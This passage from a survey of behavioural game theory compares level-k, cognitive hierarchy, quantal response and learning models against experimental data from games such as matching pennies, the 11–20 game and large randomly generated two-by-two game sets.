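| 320 cents | 89% | 96% | 28% | 16% |

For the row players, the CH prediction is clearly better than that of logit QRE with one precision for both roles, which could not predict Top more than about 85 percent of the time in the 320-cent game or less than about 35 percent in the 44-cent game. But the CH prediction depends only on which action is better, not on how much better it is. It would be the same 89 percent for a prize of 150 cents or 15 dollars.

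### The 11–20 game

In the beauty contest, a guess of 30 could come from a level-1 player, a level-2 player or someone following a hunch. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a game in which players' levels are easier to infer from their choices. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 extra shekels.

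A level-0 player, who ignores her opponent, will ask for 20. Level 1 undercuts her by asking for 19, level 2 asks for 18 and level 3 asks for 17. If level 0 chose at random instead, 19 would still be level 1's best response, because it earns 19 plus a one-in-ten chance of the bonus, or 21 on average.

The game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, because the best response to any number above 11 is to undercut it, and the best response to 11 is 20. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, every number from 15 to 20 earns 20 on average, which requires players to choose 15 or 16 half the time and 17, 18 or 19 only 45 percent of the time. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, 32 percent of players chose 17, 30 percent chose 18 and 12 percent chose 19. In total, 74 percent chose numbers that correspond to one to three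 steps of reasoning.

### Adding noise

Several models combine limited reasoning with noisy choice. They differ mainly in what people know about each other's noise.

Quantal level-k (QLk) is Wright and Leyton-Brown's name for Stahl and Wilson's 1994 model. Level-0 players choose at random, while level-1 and level-2 players follow the logit rule, each level with its own precision λ. Level-2 players know that level-1 players are noisy but may misjudge how noisy. The model has five parameters: the shares of players at two of the three levels, the true precisions of levels 1 and 2, and the precision that level-2 players attribute to level-1 players.

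When Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted QLk to ten experiments, level-2 players appeared to think level-1 players were about a third as precise as they actually were. Level-2 players may really have misjudged them, or this may be the only way the model can represent level-2 players who also expect to meet some level-0 players. Stahl and Wilson preferred the second interpretation of that parameter.

In quantal cognitive hierarchy (QCH), each level responds by the logit rule to the true mixture of the levels below it, including their noise. If the levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ and everyone shares one precision λ, the model is called Poisson-QCH and has only those two parameters. In the 320-cent game with τ = 1.5 and λ = 0.05, a level-2 column player expects the row player to choose Top 80 percent of the time and picks Left 23 percent of the time. In plain CH, she would never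 pick Left.

In Goeree and Holt's 2004 model of noisy introspection, everyone reasons in the same way rather than at different levels, and each further step of "what does she think I think" is noisier than the last. A player responds to her opponent with precision λ₀, imagines the opponent responding with precision λ₀/t, imagines the opponent imagining her with λ₀/t², and so on, where t is greater than 1. Choices far enough down the chain are practically random, so it no longer matters where the chain starts. If t were 1, the noise would not grow, and the chain could only converge to a QRE.

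With λ₀ = 0.05 and t = 2, noisy introspection predicts 97 percent Top and 15 percent Left in the 320-cent game, almost exactly what Goeree and Holt observed. The same values predict 30 percent Top in the 44-cent game, where only 8 percent of people chose it, so the close match in the 320-cent game is partly luck.

*Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) derives a similar model from the assumption that processing information takes resources. One parameter sets how precisely a person chooses, and a second sets how fast that precision falls as she reasons further.

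### What does level 0 do?

All level-based models start with an assumption about how level 0, the people who don't reason about others, behave. Because higher levels respond to the levels below them, this assumption also determines what everyone else does.

Random choice is convenient because it works in any game, but it is often implausible. Nobody who glances at a payoff table is as likely to pick a row of tiny numbers as a row of large ones. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, looked for simple rules that someone might follow without considering what the other player wants to do. Their recommended version uses four:

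- choose the action with the highest possible payoff;
- choose the action with the best worst case;
- choose an action that could lead to the most equal outcome;
- in a symmetric game, choose the action that pays best if both players choose it.

An action gets points for each rule that favours it, and level 0 chooses each action with probability proportional to its points plus a fixed amount for random choice. Level 0 ignores any rule that doesn't distinguish between the actions. The fairness rule received by far the most weight. This level 0 improved the predictions of level-k, CH and QCH, with the largest gains for level-k and CH, which lack quantal response.

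In the 320-cent game, only the first rule distinguishes between the row player's actions, and it favours Top. A level-0 row player therefore already leans towards Top, and a level-1 column player, who was indifferent before, now prefers Right. This also makes it unclear why 96 percent of row players chose Top. Some may have reasoned about their opponent, and others may just have responded to the number 320.

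Estimates of how far people reason therefore depend on how level 0 is defined. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated that 37 percent of people were at level 0 when they defined it as random choice or the four rules. When they let the rules also respond to the size of the payoffs, the estimate from the same choices in the same games rose to 65 percent.

A sufficiently flexible level 0 could take over all the strategic reasoning from the higher levels. D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) proved in *ElementaryNet* that this can happen in GameNet, a neural network that learns its level 0 from data. They found settings at which its supposedly non-strategic part predicts that the opponent will go for her largest payoff and then responds to that prediction.

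Their replacement, ElementaryNet, first reduces the two payoffs in each cell of the table to one number, such as their sum or difference, and then applies a neural network. A player needs the opponent's payoffs to predict her action and his own payoffs to choose a response, and a single number cannot preserve enough of both. D'Eon and colleagues proved that no setting of ElementaryNet amounts to a quantal response to an opponent who recognises a clearly best action.

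On 366 games from 12 studies, ElementaryNet, a flexible model of level-0 play, predicted worse on its own than a quantal cognitive hierarchy (QCH) model with two parameters. With one level of quantal response added, it predicted as well as GameNet. This is good evidence that people take at least one step of strategic reasoning, because ElementaryNet's flexibility at level 0 did not make up for leaving that step out. Adding a second and third level made the predictions worse, possibly because of overfitting.

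### Asking people how they reason

Another approach is to get people to explain their reasoning. Burchardi and Penczynski did this in 2014 by putting subjects in teams of two. Each member sent the other a suggested choice and one message arguing for it, before seeing what the other had written. Both then made a final choice, and a computer picked one of the two as the team's decision. The message was a subject's only way to influence her teammate, so she had a reason to spell out her thinking.

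Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 72 students at the University of Virginia. Research assistants read the messages and recorded how many steps of reasoning each writer took and what the writer assumed about people who don't reason strategically. In the beauty contest, 35 students revealed such an assumption, which averaged 58, somewhat above the 50 that models usually assume. The 11 students whom the assistants firmly placed at level 0 suggested 50 on average. The assumed and actual level-0 choices did not differ significantly in distribution, and Burchardi and Penczynski had found a similar match, but with only 11 level-0 students, the test could detect only a large difference.

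The same students also played a rearranged 11–20 game that Goeree, Louis and Zhang had devised. Ten boxes in a row are numbered, from left to right, 19, 18 and so on down to 11, then 20. The bonus goes to whoever picks the box just to the left of the other player's. If level 0 picks 20, level 1 should pick 11, level 2 should pick 12, and only level 9 should pick 19. Yet people mostly choose 19 and 20, and these students did too.

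Here students' beliefs about level 0 did not match how the level-0 students behaved. The students who revealed a belief about level 0 put 70 percent of the weight on 20, but only 39 percent of the 31 students at level 0 suggested 20, and about a quarter suggested 19.

Wang and colleagues note that 19 is the best response to what level-0 students actually chose, and 20 is the best response to 19, so the popular choices could be levels 1 and 2 instead of level 9. But strategic players respond to what they believe others will choose. If they expect a 70 percent chance of meeting someone who chooses 20, choosing 11 pays 25 on average and choosing 19 only about 21. Wang and colleagues' account therefore explains the choices of 19 by level-0 students better than those by anyone holding the average belief.

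Caution may explain more, since 34 of the 47 students who chose 19 or 20 mentioned securing a safe payoff. Undercutting 20 in this version means accepting 11, which beats a guaranteed 20 only if the opponent picks 20 more than 45 percent of the time. In the original game, it means accepting 19, and more than 5 percent is enough. Goeree, Louis and Zhang had explained the pattern by noisy introspection, in which people expect others to choose erratically, so betting that the opponent will pick 20 looks like a poor gamble.

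### Does a person have a level?

If someone's level were a fixed trait, researchers could measure it in one game and use it to predict that person's choices in another. Wright and Leyton-Brown cite several studies in which people's apparent levels were surprisingly stable, mostly across similar kinds of payoff table. The evidence for stability across different kinds of game is weaker. Wang and colleagues list *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, by Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), among several studies that found only limited stability.

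Their own students' levels in the beauty contest and the rearranged 11–20 game were uncorrelated when inferred from choices alone, but had a correlation of about 0.26, just short of conventional significance, when inferred from messages. Some of the apparent instability may therefore come from assuming the wrong level 0 when inferring levels from choices. That can't explain all of it, because the assistants who read the messages placed 11 of the 72 students at level 0 in one game and 31 of the same 72 in the other.

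Larger incentives may also lead people to reason further. In a version of the beauty contest with an equilibrium of 72, Camerer and colleagues estimated an average level at least twice as high when the prize was $4 per person as when it was $1, though the $4 group had only 14 people. Alaoui and Penta built a model around this idea in 2016. As Evans and Prokopenko describe it, a person takes another step of reasoning as long as she expects the gain to outweigh the mental effort, and the model separates her own capacity to reason from her beliefs about her opponent's. So someone able to take four steps will play like level 1 against a person she thinks is choosing at random.

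On this view, a level estimated from choices describes how a person reasons against a particular opponent for a particular prize. Chen, Fong and Lin (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that people's levels were more stable across games when they faced robot players whose level they knew, which fits this view well.

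## Which model best predicts people in games they play once?

If a person's level shifts with the opponent and the prize, a model that fits one set of games may predict the next set badly. We can't tell from matching pennies which model predicts best, because cognitive hierarchy (CH), noisy introspection and quantal response equilibrium (QRE) each predicted some of those choices closely and missed others. A better test is to compare all the models across many games, scoring each on games that weren't used to fit it. Two large studies have done this for one-shot games, in which people have little or no chance to learn how others play.

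### How to run the contest

A behavioural model assigns a probability to each action, and its likelihood is the product of the probabilities it assigned to the actions people took. In the 320-cent matching pennies game, 24 of the 25 row players chose Top. A model that assigns Top a probability of 85 percent has a likelihood of 0.85²⁴ × 0.15, which is about 100,000 times the likelihood under random guessing. Nash equilibrium assigns Top 50 percent, so its likelihood is the same as that of random guessing. A model that assigns Top 100 percent has a likelihood of zero, because one person chose Bottom.

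In 82 percent of the 142 games that Wright and Leyton-Brown used to compare models, some subjects took actions to which every Nash equilibrium gives zero probability. To score Nash equilibrium at all, they assumed that each player picks an action at random with some probability and otherwise follows the equilibrium, and they estimated that probability from the data. Many games also have several equilibria, so they reported the scores of the best-fitting equilibrium, the worst-fitting one and the average. The best-fitting score is an upper limit, because nobody could pick that equilibrium without already knowing what people chose.

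Payoffs need a common unit because the precision λ depends on whether they are measured in cents or dollars. Some of the experiments paid a fixed amount per point, one paid for a single game drawn at random, and several converted points into a chance of winning a cash prize. Wright and Leyton-Brown converted all the payoffs to expected cents, with a point worth between 1 and 10 cents.

They then split the games into ten parts, fitted each model on nine, scored it on the tenth, and rotated until every part had served as the test set. They repeated this ten times with different splits. *Beyond Equilibrium* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2010), a smaller comparison with 75 games, had split individual choices instead of games, so the test set could include choices from games already used for fitting. Holding out whole games mattered even for models with few parameters. A model's rank on the games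 used for fitting matched its rank on new games only 45 percent of the time, and one eight-parameter model fell from fifth place to 14th.

Researchers disagree about which scoring rule to use. Under likelihood, the penalty is unlimited when a model assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Squared error, the squared gap between predicted and observed frequencies, limits that penalty. In 2017 Wright and Leyton-Brown considered likelihood the most appropriate measure they knew. But in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023), they and their coauthors worked out which conditions a good rule should meet and recommended squared error.

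### Ten experiments and 142 games

The 2017 contest pooled 13,863 choices from ten published experiments on two-player games. QRE, which has noise but no limit on reasoning, predicted choices better than level-k and CH in some experiments and worse in others. Level-k and CH did about equally well in most experiments, so in these games it seems to matter little whether a player thinks about one lower level or all of them.

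Combining noisy choice with limited reasoning predicted people's choices much better than using either alone, as these scores on the pooled data show. This suggests that the two are not just descriptions of the same behaviour. A score of 90 means that people's choices were 10⁹⁰ times as likely under the model as under random guessing.

| Model | Parameters | Score (powers of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice, levels 0 and 1 only | 2 | 87.4 |
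| Poisson-CH (no noise above level 0) | 1 | about 90 |
| Quantal level-k (QLk), levels 0 to 2 | 5 | 108.7 |
| Poisson-QCH (cognitive hierarchy with noise) | 2 | 110.5 |
| A quantal level-k variant, levels 0 to 3 | 7 | 113.5 |

Adding noise to the cognitive hierarchy (CH) model raised its score by about 20, and adding a second level to a model of noisy level-1 play raised that model's score by about as much. The original quantal level-k (QLk) model was the best of those already in wide use. In most of the individual experiments, no model did significantly better than QLk.

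Poisson-QCH has two parameters, three fewer than QLk, and predicted better. Wright and Leyton-Brown conclude that QLk's extra flexibility hurt its predictions more than it helped. Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey had proposed the same two-parameter model in 2016. The seven-parameter variant scored higher still, but its results varied much more from one split of the data to the next. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend Poisson-QCH, which they found by comparing 29 variants on the same pool of games. Choosing a winner this way slightly inflates its score, though the effect is limited for a model with only two parameters.

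The scores look enormous because they multiply likelihoods across many choices. Each score is an average over test sets of about 1,386 choices. Per choice, Poisson-QCH typically gave the action a person took about 1.2 times the probability that random guessing would. In a game with three actions, which most of these games had, that means 40 percent instead of 33. Its lead over QLk is only about 0.3 percent per choice, so its simplicity is a stronger reason to prefer it than its accuracy.

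The ranking also depends on the kind of game. When Wright and Leyton-Brown grouped the games by structure, level-k and CH predicted play better than QRE in almost every group. But QRE predicted better than every other model, including QLk, in the 23 games that players can solve in two rounds of crossing out any action that is worse than another one whatever the other player does.

### Fewer steps than expected

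Camerer and colleagues suggested an average of τ = 1.5 steps of reasoning for CH. They called it an "omnibus guess", but later papers often cite it as an established finding. Using the pooled data, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated with more than 99 percent probability that τ is between 0.70 and 0.76. If τ is 0.73, nearly half of players are at level 0, compared with 22 percent if τ is 1.5.

The estimate was even lower, at 0.22, in the four games with more than five actions per player. This suggests that the low estimates aren't just a result of using small games, in which a player with three actions can't reveal ten steps of reasoning. Only Stahl and Wilson's 1994 experiment, the smallest with 400 choices, supported a value near 1.5.

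A low τ may reflect mistakes by people who do think. In Poisson-CH, players above level 0 never make mistakes, so the model can account for a mistake only by putting more people at level 0. Poisson-QCH allows mistakes at every level, and the estimate of τ from the same choices rises to 1.12, with λ = 0.20 for payoffs in cents. With that λ, a player choosing between two actions picks the better one 73 percent of the time if its expected payoff is 5 cents higher, and 88 percent if it is 10 cents higher.

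Even so, an estimated 33 percent of players are level 0. QLk gives almost the same figure, 32 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 29 to 35. Many earlier studies had assumed that level-0 players exist only in other players' beliefs, and some had fixed their share at zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown consider whether a flaw in their models inflates the estimates, but argue that researchers should take non-strategic play seriously.

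Goeree and Holt's matching pennies results are hard to reconcile with a third of people choosing at random. If a third did, at least 16 percent of players should take each of the two actions. Only 4 percent of row players chose Bottom in the 320-cent game, and only 8 percent chose Top in the 44-cent game. These figures are rough because there were only 25 people in each role, but they fit better with level-0 players who favor large payoffs than with level-0 players who choose at random.

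### How much is there to predict?

A likelihood score shows which model is ahead but not how far it is from the best possible prediction. People facing the same game choose differently, so no model that sees only the payoffs can predict every choice. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure that takes this into account:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error).

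A model that does no better than the naive guess scores 0 percent, and one that captures everything predictable from the payoffs scores 100.

In one set of 359 three-action games, random guessing gets about 66 percent of choices wrong and CH gets 49 percent wrong. To estimate the lowest achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues predicted each person's choice from what most other people did in the same game, which was wrong 41 percent of the time. The completeness of CH is therefore (66 − 49)/(66 − 41), or 68 percent. By that estimate, no model could avoid most of the errors CH makes.

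Completeness depends on which games the experimenter picks. CH reached 97 percent in 175 games where one action was far better than the rest against an opponent who played at random. In all these games, the action CH predicted as most likely was the level-1 action, so its predictions about higher levels added nothing to this score.

An experimenter can also choose games that make a model fail. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes how she and Fudenberg trained an algorithm to recognise games where a level-1 model would predict play badly, generated new games of that kind and had people play them. The level-1 model predicted play in these games badly, although people's choices still followed consistent patterns. Separately, they looked at games where a machine-learning model was right and the level-1 model was wrong, and noticed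 that people were avoiding risk. A level-1 model that included risk aversion predicted as well as the machine-learning model, and kept predicting well on new data.

A model might also score well because it is flexible enough to fit anything, a charge that Haile and colleagues made against QRE with unrestricted errors. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) tests for this by fitting models to invented data. A model gets a restrictiveness of 0 if it can fit any invented pattern, and 1 if it fits them no better than a simple baseline. Level-1 play with logit noise scored 0.93, CH 0.92, and CH with logit noise 0.82, so all three rule out most of what people could have done. On real choices, CH without noise was 44 percent complete, and the better of the two noisy models reached 73 percent. The paper leans towards level-1 play with logit noise as the best compromise between restrictiveness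 and completeness, a simpler model than the one Wright and Leyton-Brown chose.

### A contest on 2,416 small games

Published experiments tend to use games designed to make a point. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, avoided this by generating games at random. They drew payoffs between 1 and 50 points for 1,208 two-by-two games, or 2,416 counting each player's side separately. They sampled across the possible rankings of payoffs and kept fewer of the games in which a player has an action that is better whatever the opponent does, because these would otherwise have far outnumbered the rest.

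The players were 4,673 Americans recruited online. Each played 20 games, with a new opponent every time and no feedback, and together they made 93,460 choices.

Each game has only about 39 choices, so what other people did in a game is an unreliable guide to how someone will play it. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a neural network as the 100 percent mark for completeness. The network predicts the share of people choosing each action from the game's eight payoffs, with no theory built in. It may not be the best possible predictor, but it can't be far from it. Its mean squared error was 0.0073, and by a rough calculation about 0.004 of that comes from chance variation among 39 people.

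Nash equilibrium was 22 percent complete, which overstates its accuracy, according to the study's preprint, *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024). The preprint put Nash at 24 percent, but that figure measures only how well the predictions rise and fall with people's choices. Nash's squared error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 for a coin toss, because it often gives an action a probability of 0 or 100 percent when people are split.

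The preprint also lists scores for many combinations of the other ingredients. All the models in this table include noisy choice and risk aversion.

| Beliefs about the opponent | Same precision in every game | Precision varies by game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (opponent picks at random) | 82% | 91% |
| Level 2 | 79% | 87% |
| Level 2, may misjudge opponent's noise | 86% | 94% |
| QRE | 78% | 86% |
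| QRE, may misjudge opponent's noise | 86% | 94% |

The left-hand column doesn't show whether QRE or level-k predicts better. Without risk aversion the two are even closer, with 76.5 percent for QRE, 77.5 for level 1 and 76.5 for level 2. Their predictions probably differ too rarely in two-by-two games to separate the models. The set also leaves out every game without an equilibrium in fixed choices, including games like matching pennies, where the models differ sharply.

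Allowing players to be wrong about their opponents' noise improves both approaches by about 8 points. (The QRE version is then no longer an equilibrium, since an equilibrium requires correct beliefs.) The fitted values imply that people greatly overestimate how noisy their opponents are. In the level-2 model that lets both precisions vary by game, people's own precision averaged 9.28, and the precision they attributed to their opponents averaged 1.09. QLk showed the same pattern in the earlier contest, and here too the cause may be that players expect some opponents to choose at random.

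Every model gains 8 or 9 points in the right-hand column, where Zhu and colleagues let a neural network set the precision for each game from its payoffs and left the rest of the model unchanged. When the precision that players attribute to others could vary too, level 2 reached 96 percent and QRE 95. Letting the mix of levels vary as well raised this only to 97. For prediction here, how sharply people respond in a particular game therefore matters more than how many steps of reasoning they take or whether their beliefs are in equilibrium.

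### Why are some games noisier than others?

One of the games in the experiment gives the row player 17 or 30 points for action A, depending on which column the opponent chooses, and 34 or 15 for action B. Against a random opponent, A is worth 23.5 points on average and B is worth 24.5. To see that B is slightly better, the player has to weigh a gain of 17 in one column against a loss of 15 in the other. If B were one point better in both columns, the average difference would be the same, but B would be the obvious choice.

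Zhu and colleagues measure this difficulty with excess dissimilarity, which they borrowed from research on lotteries. It is the average gap between the two actions' payoffs in each column, minus the gap between their overall average payoffs. In this game, it is (17 + 15)/2 − 1 = 15. In the version where B is always one point better, it is 1 − 1 = 0.

It is one of seven features in their complexity index, which predicts from a game's payoffs alone how noisy people's choices will be. They selected the seven from 18 candidates using a regression method that drops features that contribute little. Choices were noisier when the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning to find, when a player's own payoffs varied more, and when the player's highest possible payoff was larger, both in absolute terms and relative to the opponent's. Choices were much less noisy when some equilibrium gave both players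 their highest payoff in the game.

Some of this may have little to do with difficulty. The logit rule implies that people become more consistent in proportion to the stakes, but the centipede game and lottery experiments suggest that they don't. The only way to correct for this when payoffs are large is to lower the model's precision. Zhu and colleagues expected a high maximum payoff to make a game simpler, because it gives players something to aim for, but it was associated with more noise. This would be expected if the index were partly correcting for the scale of the payoffs.

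Letting the precision vary can also hide other errors in the model. If the model's assumptions about people's beliefs are wrong in some game, lowering the precision moves its prediction towards 50 percent and reduces the error, even if nobody found the game confusing. So Zhu and colleagues looked for signs of difficulty other than people's choices. People took longer over games with a higher index, though the correlation was only 0.21.

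They then ran a preregistered follow-up with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, who also rated how certain they were that they had made their best choice. The index correlated at 0.23 with response time and at 0.24 with uncertainty. In games the index marked as complex, people's choices again depended less on differences in expected payoff. The correlations are small, each accounting for about 5 percent of the variation between games, but they held up on new games and people. The index captures only a third of the variation in precision the neural network found, so most of what makes people's choices noisier in some games than in others still lacks a simple description.

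*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger relationship in another set of 144 games. The paper's index combines depth of reasoning, ambiguity about the equilibrium and conflict between the players' payoffs. People chose the action that game theory prescribes less often in games with a higher index, with a correlation of −0.44.

### Fitted values do not carry over well

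The results on noise make it hard to treat λ as a trait that a person carries between games. The same person will look precise in a game with an obvious best outcome and careless in one with awkward trade-offs. The average level, τ, is no more stable, since Poisson-CH estimates ranged from 0.22 in the largest games to 1.43 in Stahl and Wilson's. Estimates also depend on the model used to fit them, so putting τ = 0.73 from Poisson-CH into Poisson-QCH will count the same mistakes twice, once as level-0 play and once as noise.

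Goeree and Holt's games show how much this can matter. With the values that Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend as a starting point, λ = 0.20 and τ = 1.12, Poisson-QCH makes these predictions:

| Prize | Top, predicted | Top, observed | Left, predicted | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 cents | 19% | 8% | 65% | 80% |
| 320 cents | 84% | 96% | 35% | 16% |

It gets every direction right, but all four predictions are too close to 50 percent. Plain CH with τ = 1.5, the value rejected in the contest, comes closer on all four. Parameter values that work best on average over ten experiments can still work poorly for any one of them, so Wright and Leyton-Brown advise refitting the model for each application.

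Often there are no data for refitting τ. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses CH as a benchmark for predicting play in 1,500 new games, for which no human data existed, so it took τ from the literature. An AI system that meets a person in an unfamiliar situation would be in much the same position. In that case it makes sense to try a range of values for τ and check whether the conclusion changes.

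Simple models may still predict better than complicated ones in new settings. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) found that machine-learning models predicted how people value lotteries better than standard economic models did within a domain, but worse when moved to a new one. This may not hold for games. When Zhu and colleagues applied models fitted in their main experiment to the follow-up, the versions with game-specific precision still predicted better than those with fixed precision. But the new games came from the same generator, so this was a much easier test than applying the models to a different kind of game.

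### Where Nash equilibrium predicts well

Wright and Leyton-Brown found that Nash equilibrium with random errors predicted worse than every behavioural model in eight of the ten experiments. On the pooled data, its best-fitting version had people choosing at random well over half the time.

One of the two exceptions was a 1995 experiment by Stahl and Wilson, whose subjects were senior undergraduates in finance and accounting. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that this unusual group may explain the result. But they also cite an experiment in which professional game theorists departed from Nash equilibrium, so training does not guarantee equilibrium play.

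Nash equilibrium also did relatively well in the half of Goeree and Holt's games that they called treasures, which they chose because people play them roughly as Nash predicts. Examples are matching pennies with equal prizes and the traveler's dilemma with a large penalty. Even there, Nash beat QLk only if one picked the best-fitting equilibrium after seeing the choices. On average, the equilibria predicted poorly. A modeller using Nash for a game with several equilibria therefore needs a reason besides fit to expect a particular one, such as a convention that both players know.

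A person might not play a Nash equilibrium because she can't work it out, doubts that her opponent can, or doesn't know which of several equilibria her opponent has in mind (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2010). These reasons are all weaker when an equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoff, and Zhu and colleagues found that people choose most consistently in such games. But level-1 and level-2 players will often pick the equilibrium action there too, so these games provide little evidence for Nash equilibrium over rival models.

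Almost all of this evidence comes from small games with modest stakes. Every game in both studies had two players. Most of Wright and Leyton-Brown's games gave each player three actions, and all of Zhu and colleagues' gave each player two. Zhu and colleagues paid a bonus of at most 50 cents, based on one game out of 20. Wright and Leyton-Brown expect similar results with more players, because earlier experiments suggest that people treat a group of opponents much like a single one, but they had no data to check this. Players in these games also saw a table of every payoff, whereas people outside the laboratory often have to guess what the outcomes are worth to themselves and others.

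## Do the models still hold when people play the same game many times?

Most people who use an AI system use it repeatedly, so they can learn from earlier interactions. If people learn to play a Nash equilibrium with experience, the models that did best in the contests on one-shot games describe only beginners.

### Two hundred rounds of the same game

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, had 864 students at the University of Bonn each play one of 12 two-by-two games 200 times. Like matching pennies, each game has only a mixed Nash equilibrium. The students were in 108 groups of eight, with four in each role. In every round they played a random opponent from their group, then saw what that opponent had chosen and earned.

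Selten and Chmura compared five solution concepts for play that has settled down. Besides Nash equilibrium and QRE, they tested three that describe how people might use their experience:

- In action-sampling equilibrium, a player recalls a few of her opponents' past choices and best-responds to that sample.
- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, she recalls a few past payoffs from each of her own actions and picks the action with the higher total.
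- In impulse balance equilibrium, she checks after each round what her other action would have paid. If it would have paid more, she feels an impulse to switch, which grows with the shortfall. Play settles when the impulses in the two directions balance on average.

One of the games had these payoffs, in points:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| **Down** | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

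Down guarantees the row player 9 points, and impulse balance counts any loss below that guarantee twice. If she picks Up against Right, she earns 0 instead of the 10 she would have earned from Down. Nine of those 10 lost points count double, so her impulse towards Down is 19. If she picks Down against Left, she earns one point less than she would have from Up, so her impulse towards Up is 1.

Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff-sampling, action-sampling, QRE and Nash equilibrium. Impulse balance's lead over payoff-sampling could have been due to chance.

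### What the reanalysis changed

Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2009), in *A Correction and Re-Examination of 'Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games'*, found errors in these calculations. Selten and Chmura had estimated λ at 8.84, which is so high that QRE made almost the same predictions as Nash equilibrium. The corrected value is 1.05, according to Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*. The best sample size for action-sampling also rose, from 7 past choices to 12. (Selten and Chmura had first chosen 7 because of a famous psychology paper on how many items short-term memory can hold.)

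For the game above, the correction moves QRE much closer to what people did:

| | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 9% | 91% |
| QRE, original λ of 8.84 | 7% | 88% |
| QRE, corrected λ of 1.05 | 4% | 64% |
| Action-sampling, 12 choices | 9% | 71% |
| Payoff-sampling, 6 payoffs per action | 7% | 64% |
| Impulse balance | 7% | 58% |
| *Observed* | *8%* | *69%* |

Across all 12 games, Brunner and colleagues found that Nash equilibrium clearly fitted worst and the other four concepts fitted about equally well. The published version, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games: Comment* (2011), reaches the same conclusion. It also adds loss aversion, originally built only into impulse balance, to QRE and the two sampling concepts. With this change, all three fitted data from earlier experiments better than impulse balance did.

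Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games: Reply*, accepted the corrections but not the four-way tie. Using a different statistical test, they found that both sampling concepts predicted significantly better than QRE over the 108 groups. They also argued that the result on loss aversion did not generalise beyond a single game. In their 12 games, adding loss aversion made both sampling concepts predict less accurately.

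The two sides agree about Nash equilibrium but disagree about fairly small differences between the alternative models, which make similar predictions in these games. Researchers have since refitted the data with correlated QRE too. As in one-shot games, a λ estimated on one set of games transfers poorly to another, and the estimates in the reanalysis ranged from 0 to 3.62.

Noti used the Bonn data to infer payoffs from choices. She hid one payoff at a time and estimated it from how often people had chosen each action. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 22 points. The typical error (root mean square) was 3.4 points when she assumed Nash equilibrium, 2.8 with either QRE or impulse balance, 2.6 with payoff-sampling and 2.4 with action-sampling.

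The quantal regret method had the lowest error, 2.3 points, though the difference from action-sampling was not statistically significant. A player's regret is how much more she could have earned by sticking to one action throughout. The method assumes only that people are less likely to play in ways that leave them with high regret, so it can be used even if play hasn't reached an equilibrium.

### Does play move towards Nash equilibrium?

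Nash equilibrium predicted the second hundred rounds in Bonn better than the first hundred, so people moved towards it. But it was still the least accurate of the five models, and Selten and Chmura could not tell whether play had stopped changing by round 200.

Playing more rounds may not bring people to equilibrium. In an experiment by Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025), 50 rounds of play seemed to be heading for a perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium. When they extended the game to as many as 250 rounds, people did not converge on it.

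When McKelvey and Palfrey introduced QRE, they expected λ to rise as people learned a game, because more experienced players should be better at judging what each action is worth. They fitted λ separately to earlier and later rounds of several published experiments, and it generally rose, though not in every case.

A rising λ doesn't show what people have learned. If beginners misjudge their opponents, QRE can only treat the resulting mistakes as noise. As the beginners' beliefs improve, the estimate of λ rises, even if they respond to those beliefs no more sharply than before.

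### Learning models

Learning models describe the process itself. One of the best known is experience-weighted attraction, which Camerer and Ho published in 1999. It gives each action a score, called its attraction, and updates all the scores after every round:

Aⱼ(t) = [φN(t − 1)Aⱼ(t − 1) + wⱼπⱼ(t)] / N(t), where N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1.

Here πⱼ(t) is the payoff that action j gave, or would have given, against the opponent's action in round t. The weight wⱼ is 1 for the action the player took and δ for the others. The parameter φ sets how quickly old attractions fade, and N counts past rounds, with ρ discounting the older ones. The logit rule then turns the attractions into choice probabilities.

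Suppose the row player in the 320-cent matching pennies game picks Bottom and her opponent picks Left. She earns 40 cents, and Top would have paid 320. If δ is 0, 40 goes towards Bottom and nothing goes towards Top. This is reinforcement learning, in which she learns only from what she received. If δ is one half, 160 goes towards Top, and if δ is 1, the full 320 does. When δ is 1 and ρ equals φ, learning this way is the same as forming a belief from the opponent's past choices and responding to it.

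An equilibrium gives the same prediction for round 200 whatever happened in the first 199 rounds. A learning model's prediction depends on that history, so it predicts different behavior for two identical people whose opponents chose differently. If one of the players is an AI, the person learns partly from its past choices, and if the AI keeps adapting, the person's behavior may never stabilize.

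Learning models are harder to use, however. Selten and Chmura looked for a good stationary concept because learning models involve many details that can affect the result, and working out their predictions may take a huge number of simulations.

### Levels of reasoning in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

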